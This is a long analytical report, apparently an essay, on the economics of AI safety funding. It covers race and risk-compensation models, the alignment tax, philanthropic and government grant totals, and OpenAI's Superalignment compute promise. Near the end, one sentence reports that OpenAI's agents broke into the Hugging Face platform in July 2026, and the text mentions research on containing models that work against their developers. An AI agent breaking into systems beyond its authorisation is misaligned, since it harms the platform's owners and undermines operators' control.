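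Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn uniformly from wide ranges, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP (about $850 per American per year) in 65% of the runs, zero in 33%, and rarely in between. Drawing the inputs this way reflects ignorance of their true values rather than evidence about them, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number. However, his range for the risk is low for the field. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median respondent put it at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

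Large alignment budgets therefore don't require longtermism, even though critics such as Gebru and Torres trace much of the concern to it. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach the same conclusion about spending to prevent catastrophes in general. They add that a democratic government shouldn't rely on the longtermist argument, because it would justify reducing existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

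In Jones's model, whoever spends on safety pays the whole cost and receives the whole benefit. An AI company pays for its own precautions, but most of the people those precautions protect are outside the company, and it also has competitors.

### Racing against a rival

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions make no difference. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

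Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 that can see each other's capabilities, 0.9 and 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, it would score 0.5, and its rival could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.1. The rival would do so because even a slim chance of success is worth more to it than losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.3, the gap between the two capabilities. It then wins the race, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The average gap between two random capabilities is a third, so the average risk is two thirds.

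The teams may not know even their own capabilities, for example when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In that case, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε, and winning instead of losing is worth s to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut reduces its expected payoff by ε. The expected gain, sε, equals the expected loss, ε/2, when s = 1/2, so the risk is 50%.

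The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% for two teams to 1.3% for five. Ignorance is always the safest state in this model, which is a difficulty for the view that AI companies should be more open about their progress.

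In this model, every team fears disaster and knows the exact odds, yet the teams still take enormous risks. This supports the competition account's claim that racing doesn't prove a developer's fear is insincere. However, the model assumes that skipping precautions helps a team win, which Zuckerberg would dispute.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the more capable team always wins. In their model, luck also matters, and a race is "decisive" to the extent that a small lead makes victory likely. When a race isn't very decisive, cutting corners improves a team's chances too little to justify the risk of an accident, so no one does it. As decisiveness rises, the danger is at first greatest when each team knows only its own capability, and openness about capabilities becomes the most dangerous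 condition only when the race is highly decisive. Their summary, *Information in risky technology races*, concludes that developers should probably reveal their capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. It also considers races in which a loser can cause a disaster, which seems closer to the situation of AI companies that all run powerful models. In such races, each team bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and the total risk rises.

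These models don't measure time in months or years, so they can't be used to estimate how much a race shortens development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes a timeline. Three companies divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and each keeps its safety share fixed. The danger rises with an AI's capability and with how fast that capability grows, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If a common rule set every company's research share at the level best for the three together, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

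Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of AI development. Gan then adjusted how much an early arrival helps a company win the commercial prize until the racing companies chose the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how much competition it would take to explain such a race, not that competition makes AI development fast. At that speed, a month's delay would lower the cumulative danger by 0.083. Impatience and each company's neglect of the harm it does to the others could justify accepting only 0.0075 of that danger to arrive a month sooner, so competition has to account for the rest. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed race.

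The model also treats safety spending and pace separately. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute but kept racing, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, still far above the 4.1% under a common rule. A company that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the companies race as before, even if the audits reduce some of the danger.

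*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak safety standards for the specialist alone can backfire, but adequate standards for both can raise safety and performance above the unregulated level.

### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether AI systems would be safer if researchers found an inexpensive way to align most of them and explained it to every company. In their model, each company chooses a point on a curve that gives the best performance available at each level of safety. The discovery would let a company reduce risk without losing performance, but it would also let the company release a more powerful and riskier system to beat its rivals. Competition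 can cancel the entire safety gain, according to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* by Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app.

Economists call this risk compensation. The classic example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

Companies compensate for safety improvements most when they have been holding back for the sake of safety and could build something much more powerful. They cannot compensate once they reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. From there, any safety improvement reduces risk. This implies that alignment research may help most at companies that don't worry about safety, since they are already going as fast as they can. A small improvement may achieve nothing at a company whose leaders fear extinction,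 because it removes part of their reason for restraint.

The effect doesn't need a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single developer that chooses the capability of its system, C, after outsiders have done an amount S of safety work. Everyone survives with probability e^(−C/S). The developer values survival at C + k and catastrophe at 0, where k is the value it places on life without AI. It maximises

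(C + k) e^(−C/S),

which gives C = S − k whenever S is larger than k. The probability of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k = 0, meaning the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, the probability of survival is about 37% however much safety work anyone does. Higher capability exactly offsets the gain from safety work when three conditions hold: k = 0, capability has no ceiling, and safety work lets the developer raise capability in proportion without adding risk.

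If k is positive, which is more plausible, safety work lowers the probability of survival. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 leads the developer to raise C from 1 to 3, and the probability falls from 61% to 47%. But if a ceiling on capability stops the developer from going beyond C = 1, the same safety work raises the probability from 61% to 78%.

Aviation has gone through both stages. If aeroplanes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash in total. Once flying became common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from recklessness.

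Studies of drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, find strong compensation, which fits the theory, since going slightly faster often wins a race. Many studies of ordinary drivers find little or none. A reply to the essay questions whether the problem applies to AI yet, because companies aren't holding back much. The essay calls this a reasonable guess about the present but argues that compensation will matter more as systems become dangerous enough for companies to restrain themselves. It adds that the standard formula for importance, tractability and neglectedness leaves out such reactions, including the possibility that a developer does less safety work itself because outsiders are doing it.

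### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put it into a race model in which companies buy compute and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B X_p^β and s = A X_s^α p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and safety, A and B are constants, and s is the odds that the company avoids a disaster. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute. When the alignment tax, θ, is high, better performance makes safety take much more compute. When θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

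If a company doubles both budgets, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by 16% when θ = 1.5 and rise by 19% when θ = 0.5. Among identical companies, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ > α/β. A company could therefore spend a constant share of its budget on safety and still become more dangerous every year.

The same model is relevant to the acceleration account's complaint about worried donors who back a safety-minded company. If one company gets a large enough subsidy, its rivals can't compete, and it can shift its resources to safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a company much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one only somewhat more worried often makes a disaster more likely.

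Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes between reducing how much usefulness is lost to safety measures and persuading the developer to give up more usefulness for safety. Both help if the developer shares the funder's worries and is only in a hurry, because it will then choose the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost. Capability research can even help if each further advance is worth less to such a developer than the last, because a stronger position lets it give up more usefulness for safety, although advances soon spread to its rivals. This reasoning fails when a company adopts safety measures to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff. It will then adopt whatever satisfies them, and an alignment method that sacrifices less usefulness may go unused because nobody outside the company knows to ask for it.

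### Changing the order of research

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of slowing all technology. The case is strongest if someone will build advanced AI regardless of what others do, because people may still be able to influence what researchers understand by then. A donor can also act on it without waiting for rival companies or governments to agree on a limit.

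Gan's model illustrates why the order could matter. Safety knowledge protects people at every later level of capability, and a year of safety research at the assumed rate cuts the danger at each of those levels by almost two thirds. Three quarters of the danger in a full-speed race falls in the last three months, so safety research finished before then provides most of the benefit. This benefit depends on the research producing knowledge. If it produced none, slower development could expose people to dangerous systems for longer.

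The main objection is that safety and capability research are hard to separate. RLHF may have helped companies develop more advanced models and made them comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back.

Funding safety work that overlaps with capability work can waste money even when it doesn't speed up development. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that if scores on a safety test rise closely with general capability, future models will probably do better on the test anyway. A donor who funds that improvement is paying for something the industry was about to produce. The paper recommends that funding go to problems that don't lessen as models become more capable, and that developers claim better safety only when safety has improved relative to capability.

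*Notes on risk compensation* suggests choosing work that improves the safety of a system a company would release anyway, rather than work that makes a far more powerful system safe enough that the company is tempted to release it. The essay also gives a reason to work on more distant systems. Developers are likely to fix the system they are about to sell, so outside work on later systems is less likely to replace something they would have done themselves. Redwood Research argues that the effect of capability research depends partly on whether a careful or a careless developer gets the results, which complicates the choice further.

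### Measured and assumed parameters

| Model | Inputs with data behind them | Inputs the modellers assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, tractability, neglectedness | Approximate spending on the field | The logarithmic curve; no reaction from anyone else |
| Jones | The value US agencies put on a life; consumption per person | Extinction risk; how much of it money can remove, and how easily |
| Armstrong and colleagues | None | Enmity; the range of capabilities; how far cutting safety helps a team win |
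| *Notes on risk compensation* | None for AI; studies of drivers | How survival depends on capability and safety work; the value of life without AI |
| Jensen and colleagues | How performance grows with compute; thinner evidence for safety | The size of the alignment tax; the cost of a disaster |
| Gan | None from company records | The growth of compute; the speed and danger of the race; returns to safety research |

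The $10 million value of a life is among the best-supported numbers, but it comes largely from what people accept or pay for small changes in their own risk of dying. Jones has to extrapolate from that to an event that kills everyone at once.

The most important unknown is how far an extra dollar of alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe. It appears in the funder's calculation as tractability, in Jones's model as η and in Gan's as the rate at which safety research adds knowledge. There are no past catastrophes to estimate it from, but researchers can test how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants choose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind makes them more likely to choose the unsafe option. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weak teams also favour unsafe development when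 each team knows only its own capability. Unlike AI developers, the experiment's participants had no shareholders or safety staff, and their choices put nobody outside the experiment at risk.

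## What grant records show about philanthropic and public money

Estimates of annual spending on AI safety from about the past decade range from a few million dollars to more than a billion. Most of the difference comes from growth in spending, but the estimates also count different things. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field would spend about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours put the 2019 figure at about $40 million. It counted only money from effective altruists and relied on the grant database of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

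Coefficient Giving's own totals are the best recent series. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building doubled between 2024 and 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, provides an outside count in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide for applicants and donors. The 1 November 2026 edition gives a higher figure for 2025.

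| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | The whole field's spending, as estimated by the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Effective altruists' spending, as estimated by 80,000 Hours |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2025 | $409 million | All 2025 grants in two of Coefficient's public lists, added up by Manifund |
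| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient's forecast for technical AI safety, security and field-building |

The sixfold rise from 2024 to 2026 uses one definition, so it is more reliable than any comparison with 2017 or 2019, even though the 2026 figure is a forecast. The growth surprised Coefficient Giving too. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. In August Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

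### Why the totals for one funder disagree

In 2025, Coefficient gave $157 million, $351 million, $409 million or more than $1 billion, depending on what one includes. The lowest figure is for the technical AI safety team alone, and the highest covers every cause, including malaria and farm animals.

The gap between $351 million and $409 million is harder to explain. Manifund added $324.3 million from Coefficient's fund for AI to $85.0 million from its fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk, which could make the total too high because the second fund also covers risks such as pandemics. The total also misses grants that aren't on the public lists. According to Berger's letter, the technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, while the list for the whole AI fund has only 189. Some of the largest grants of 2026 are missing as well, including $160 million for Resolution, a new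 alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent a quarter of that amount on AI safety in 2019.

Yearly totals are also hard to interpret because Coefficient counts a grant when it commits the money, although the recipient may spend it over several years. A $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three years, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research covers two. The total for a year with many long grants therefore overstates the money available to researchers that year. Coefficient also revises its lists. In two weeks of September 2026, the 2025 total for the catastrophic risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

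Sources describe the $1 billion for 2026 differently. Manifund describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks, while Coefficient applies it to AI and separately reports more than $150 million for biosecurity. Berger expected to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* attributes about half of that to global health charities. The other half is too small to cover $1 billion for AI, the biosecurity grants and everything else, so at least one of these figures must be imprecise or out of date.

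### One fortune behind several funders

Manifund's table covers thirteen funders and counts only their work on AI safety. Many entries are best guesses, and money that passes from one funder to another can appear twice.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Founded, or began funding AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 2015 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2025 |
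| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 2018 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 2019 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | No date |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 2019 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | 2023 |
| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | About $53 million | Various |

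Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the total expected in 2026. The drop depends partly on poorly supported figures. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page Longview has since removed, and the OpenAI Foundation has not yet said where its money is going.

Counting organisations also makes the field look more varied than it is. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works through Coefficient. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round. The rest came from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder who backed the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons.

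The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million from a "diverse group of leading organizations" (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). A copy of Coefficient's grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026) lists $28.7 million in recommended support for FAR.AI over three years. If the two totals describe the same commitments, the other funders together supplied only a small part of the money.

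Few people make these grant decisions. A recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, tells applicants they would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Having so few decision-makers lets a worried funder act quickly, but a project they dislike may have no other source of funding. Coefficient acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that Good Ventures is badly placed to support some organisations and that other donors can often find better opportunities among them.

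### Whether belief came before the money

In July 2026, an earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin reported that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that the growing prominence of AI had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. If that is right, the big funders were worried before the concern became popular, as the field-building account predicts.

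Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund all started before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Together they gave about 95% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025. Their share is expected to fall in 2026, to about 85% of the total without the OpenAI Foundation and 74% with it. Astralis, which was missing from the July edition, plans to reach about $100 million in 2026 from more than a dozen donors. In September, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years.

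An organisation's age doesn't always show how long its donors have been worried about AI. Longview mainly advises other philanthropists, who may have become worried only last year. The table also leaves out donors who lost interest. The Navigation Fund, for example, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have materialised.

The record is clearest for Moskovitz and Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago to help reduce risk from AI. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that people then found the interest "really weird". He recalled the reasoning as a low probability of an enormous outcome, which is the simplest form of the argument from extinction. Berger has every reason to flatter his organisation's foresight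 ten years later, but the dates of the grants fit his account. In 2015 Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook, had little to gain from public fear of AI. These early grants are the best evidence in the financial records that belief in the risk came before money.

Fear of extinction explains why the funders entered the field better than it explains why they now spend so much. Berger was sceptical about the work on AI for years and changed his mind as models kept improving. The head of Coefficient's AI grantmaking expects that transformative AI may arrive sooner, citing rapid progress, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of the models. Most of the money followed public evidence of this kind, though people who were already worried were ready to act on it.

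Contrary to the diversion account's prediction, this growth has not come at the expense of other causes at Coefficient, at least in absolute terms. The organisation is also sharply increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, although it calls the surge in global health a one-off. These increases don't test the critics' more specific complaint, because work on discrimination or labour conditions in the AI industry might have received some of the money if it had not gone to work on extinction risk.

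### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million for general support, which was most of the roughly $43 million it committed to technical AI safety that year. The $9 million estimate for the whole field cannot have included this grant. Estimates of safety spending in 2017 can therefore differ almost fivefold, depending on whether they count OpenAI as part of the field.

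The general-support grant to OpenAI complicates the use of safety grants as a measure of alignment research. OpenAI published important safety work, including early research on learning from human preferences, but it also became a leading developer of the technology its donor feared. General support can pay for either activity, and once the money enters a common budget, nobody can trace which work it funded.

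The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is one of the clearest cases for the acceleration account, because the donor, date and recipient are all known, but it is unclear how much the grant sped up AI development. Investors had put more than $11 billion into OpenAI by early 2024, nearly 400 times the size of the grant. But early money can matter more than later money, and Tuna says the couple backed these laboratories before it was obvious that they would make money. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have raised the $30 million elsewhere in 2017, or what it would have cut if it hadn't.

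Tuna and Moskovitz gave money to OpenAI out of fear that AI could cause human extinction, but they never acquired a stake in the company. The same fear led Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, when both companies still presented themselves as focused on safety. His Anthropic shares were worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

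The other informative case is a funder that closed within a year. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched a philanthropic Future Fund in February 2022. By August the fund had given an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects, including $5 million to Ought, which was building a research tool called Elicit. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed. Many grantees who had received money in the previous three months had to return it.

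At the time, $32 million was a large part of the field's income. Open Philanthropy gave only about $46 million to AI safety in all of 2023. The fund appeared and disappeared within ten months for reasons unrelated to AI, which makes it close to a natural experiment. The more of its grantees that closed or left the field, instead of finding other money and carrying on, the more the fund had mattered. Redwood Research, which had received $6.6 million from FTX, survived with continued support from Open Philanthropy, but it was already one of that funder's favourites. Smaller projects without such a backer would be a better test.

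The collapse also showed that donors can fund the causes that concern them only while their wealth lasts, and much of the next new wealth will come from AI companies. Smith cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff could bring $370 billion of new philanthropic assets, for all causes, if both companies went public. Anthropic has since gone public, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) by Austin Chen, who founded Manifund. Chen asks what would happen if frontier developers lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI.

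TNW argues that a crash would shrink the budget for auditing AI just when the case for auditing it became stronger. A commenter on Chen's questions thought instead that safety funding would be worth much less after a crash. Either could be right, depending on why valuations fell. If models had stopped improving, the danger would probably be further away. If the cause was a price war or a government takeover, the models would be as dangerous as before, and the people studying them would have less money.

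### Government money and mixed funds

Governments began paying for AI safety on a large scale in 2023. The UK announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and its Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about $74 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. Canada's safety institute received about $36.5 million. These budgets cover several years and include staff and model testing as well as research grants, so adding them to annual philanthropic totals would not give a meaningful figure.

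The institute's Alignment Project is closer to a philanthropic fund. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, announced the first awards, which went to 60 projects in eight countries from a pool of more than £27 million. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers may also get access to computing power.

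The UK AI alignment project combines public and private money. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the other supporters, alongside British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropic funds. In the US, the National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024 included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Labelling these programmes as government spending overstates what taxpayers contributed, and also counting them under each donor counts some of the money twice.

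British ministers gave reasons for funding the 60 projects that have little to do with extinction. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that people must trust AI before the country can benefit from it. The government's release links alignment to faster adoption in hospitals and public services, though it also warns that powerful models could become hard to control. A government that wanted only economic growth might fund the same projects, so the funding is very weak evidence of how many officials fear a catastrophe.

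Company donations to outside researchers have been much smaller than the leading philanthropic grants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced a fund of more than $10 million in October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI safety summit. One group of 11 recipients shared more than $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now appears to be winding down. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project also coincided with a summit, in India. If companies give out of self-interest, their grants should follow publicity, and these did. But governments also ask companies for money at summits, so sincere donors would probably have given at much the same times. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged computing power for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.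 NVIDIA valued the gift at $250 million over five years, though it may cost the company much less to provide.

### The OpenAI Foundation's unpublished grants

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could soon be the second-largest funder in the field. Its website lists "AI resilience" as one of three priority programmes, and in June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants under that programme. Manifund's forecast of $250 million for the year builds on this statement. By 1 November the foundation had still not published a list of recipients.

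Even a complete list of grants would need sorting, because AI resilience covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. One recipient has announced a $17.2 million grant to look for dangerous pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. This isn't alignment research, though it could save many lives in a pandemic, whether or not AI had helped to cause it.

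The foundation can publish such lists when it chooses. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 community organisations on 1 October that would share $50 million. The delay in naming the AI resilience grantees may have an innocent cause, such as unfinished contracts. Until the foundation publishes that list, outsiders cannot check how much of the money goes to alignment, or whether any goes to researchers who criticise OpenAI.

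### Rules on conflicts of interest

A funder that owns part of an AI company has a reason to treat it leniently, and several funders have adopted rules to address this. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They no longer profit personally if Anthropic's value rises, but they do have more to give away. A funder who cares mainly about the good that more giving could do would therefore still want the company to succeed.

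Coefficient Giving has started to invest in for-profit companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity, and it also funds AI policy work that could affect those companies. Under a rule from October 2026, it will by default give any shares from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which announced the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects the investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

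Giving away so much equity is a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because Good Ventures would have given the money to charity anyway. It does give up control over which charity benefits, which matters to a funder that thinks AI is the more urgent problem. The rule removes the financial reason to favour the companies Coefficient invests in, but it covers only those companies. A grantmaker can also want to please future donors or a possible future employer, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger answered that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

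Astralis refuses money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. This is the strictest of these rules and probably forgoes the most money, since employees of AI companies may soon be among the largest donors. The Alignment Project accepts money from OpenAI but guards against the company's influence through a separate selection process run by the UK institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI's assurance that its money doesn't influence which projects receive grants. However, the institute also depends on AI companies for access to their models.

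### The comparison with capital spending

Tuna contrasts this philanthropy with the "hundreds of billions of dollars going into making AI more capable". The thirteen funders in Manifund's table expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the same year. That is roughly $390 for every dollar of grants, down from about $720 in 2025.

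The comparison shows how small the field is beside the industry, but it is a poor guide to whether the field has enough money. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment. Much of that capacity serves existing customers, some has nothing to do with AI, and a little of it runs safety experiments. The grant total leaves out what frontier developers spend on their own safety teams. A data centre also costs billions regardless of what its owner learns from it, while a mathematician who finds a flaw in a method for supervising models may need only a salary. The ratio nearly halved in a year, but that is not evidence that the world became twice as safe.

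The value of more safety spending depends on how much risk another dollar would remove, which Charles Jones tries to work out with a model. In his simulations, the best level of spending was nearly always either nothing or at least 1% of GDP, which for the United States is roughly $290 billion a year. The $1.85 billion falls between the two, so on his assumptions philanthropists are giving either far too little or more than they should. Comparing their giving with spending on data centres doesn't show which.

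Money may not be the main constraint. Coefficient says that it is limited mainly by staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, doubling the budget this year would mostly raise salaries and lower the standard for grants. Coefficient was recruiting when it made these claims, so it may have had a reason to emphasise the shortage, but its rapid growth makes them believable.

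### Good research, and research that would have happened anyway

A grant shows that somebody thought a project was promising, sometimes without having had much time to investigate it. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, says that he could not seriously investigate every application that looked exciting, even though he worked well beyond the required hours. In its 2026 round, the fund planned to give $2 million to $4 million through a track called Freedom but recommended $31 million. The head of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications recommended by evaluators never received money. A rejected project in that round may have been as good as a funded one.

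It is harder still to establish whether someone else would have paid. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in two outside groups to investigate, one of which was Redwood Research. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. When Smith asked whether such organisations would exist without philanthropy, Berger replied that they clearly would not.

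He is probably right about Redwood itself. No customer was paying for research on how to contain a model that works against its developers, and government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. But without Redwood, some of its staff might have done similar research at a university or an AI company. OpenAI would still have needed somebody to investigate, and might have paid a commercial security firm.

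The grants that most plausibly made a difference were small and early. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, the mentoring programme for new safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year. Few other donors were looking for such projects in 2019, so the programme may well not have existed without the grant. But MATS is a success that a funder would choose to cite, and a fair test would follow every grant Coefficient made that year, including the ones that led nowhere.

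## What company resources show about priorities

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, the processing power needed to train, run and study AI models, is scarce at every frontier developer, so a company that gives this much to alignment has less for building and selling products.

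The words "to date" fixed the amount at its July 2023 level while the company kept growing. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year and the team received 20% of the 2023 level each year, the team's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. The tripling is only an illustration, but OpenAI did grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. "Secured" is also vague, since it could mean only the chips OpenAI was already running or include capacity it had ordered for later years.

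The team reportedly never received even the fixed amount. People familiar with its work told Fortune, in a story published in May 2024, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month. The team disbanded soon after Sutskever quit, according to a 2025 MIT Technology Review interview excerpted in OODA Loop's *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI’s research*.

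OpenAI then described the promise differently, telling US senators in 2024 that the 20% was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that it was keeping the commitment. The original announcement is hard to read that way, because it introduced the Superalignment team and assigned the compute to the same effort. Under the later account, compute spent on filtering dangerous requests or testing products before release could count toward the 20%, even if the Superalignment team received none.

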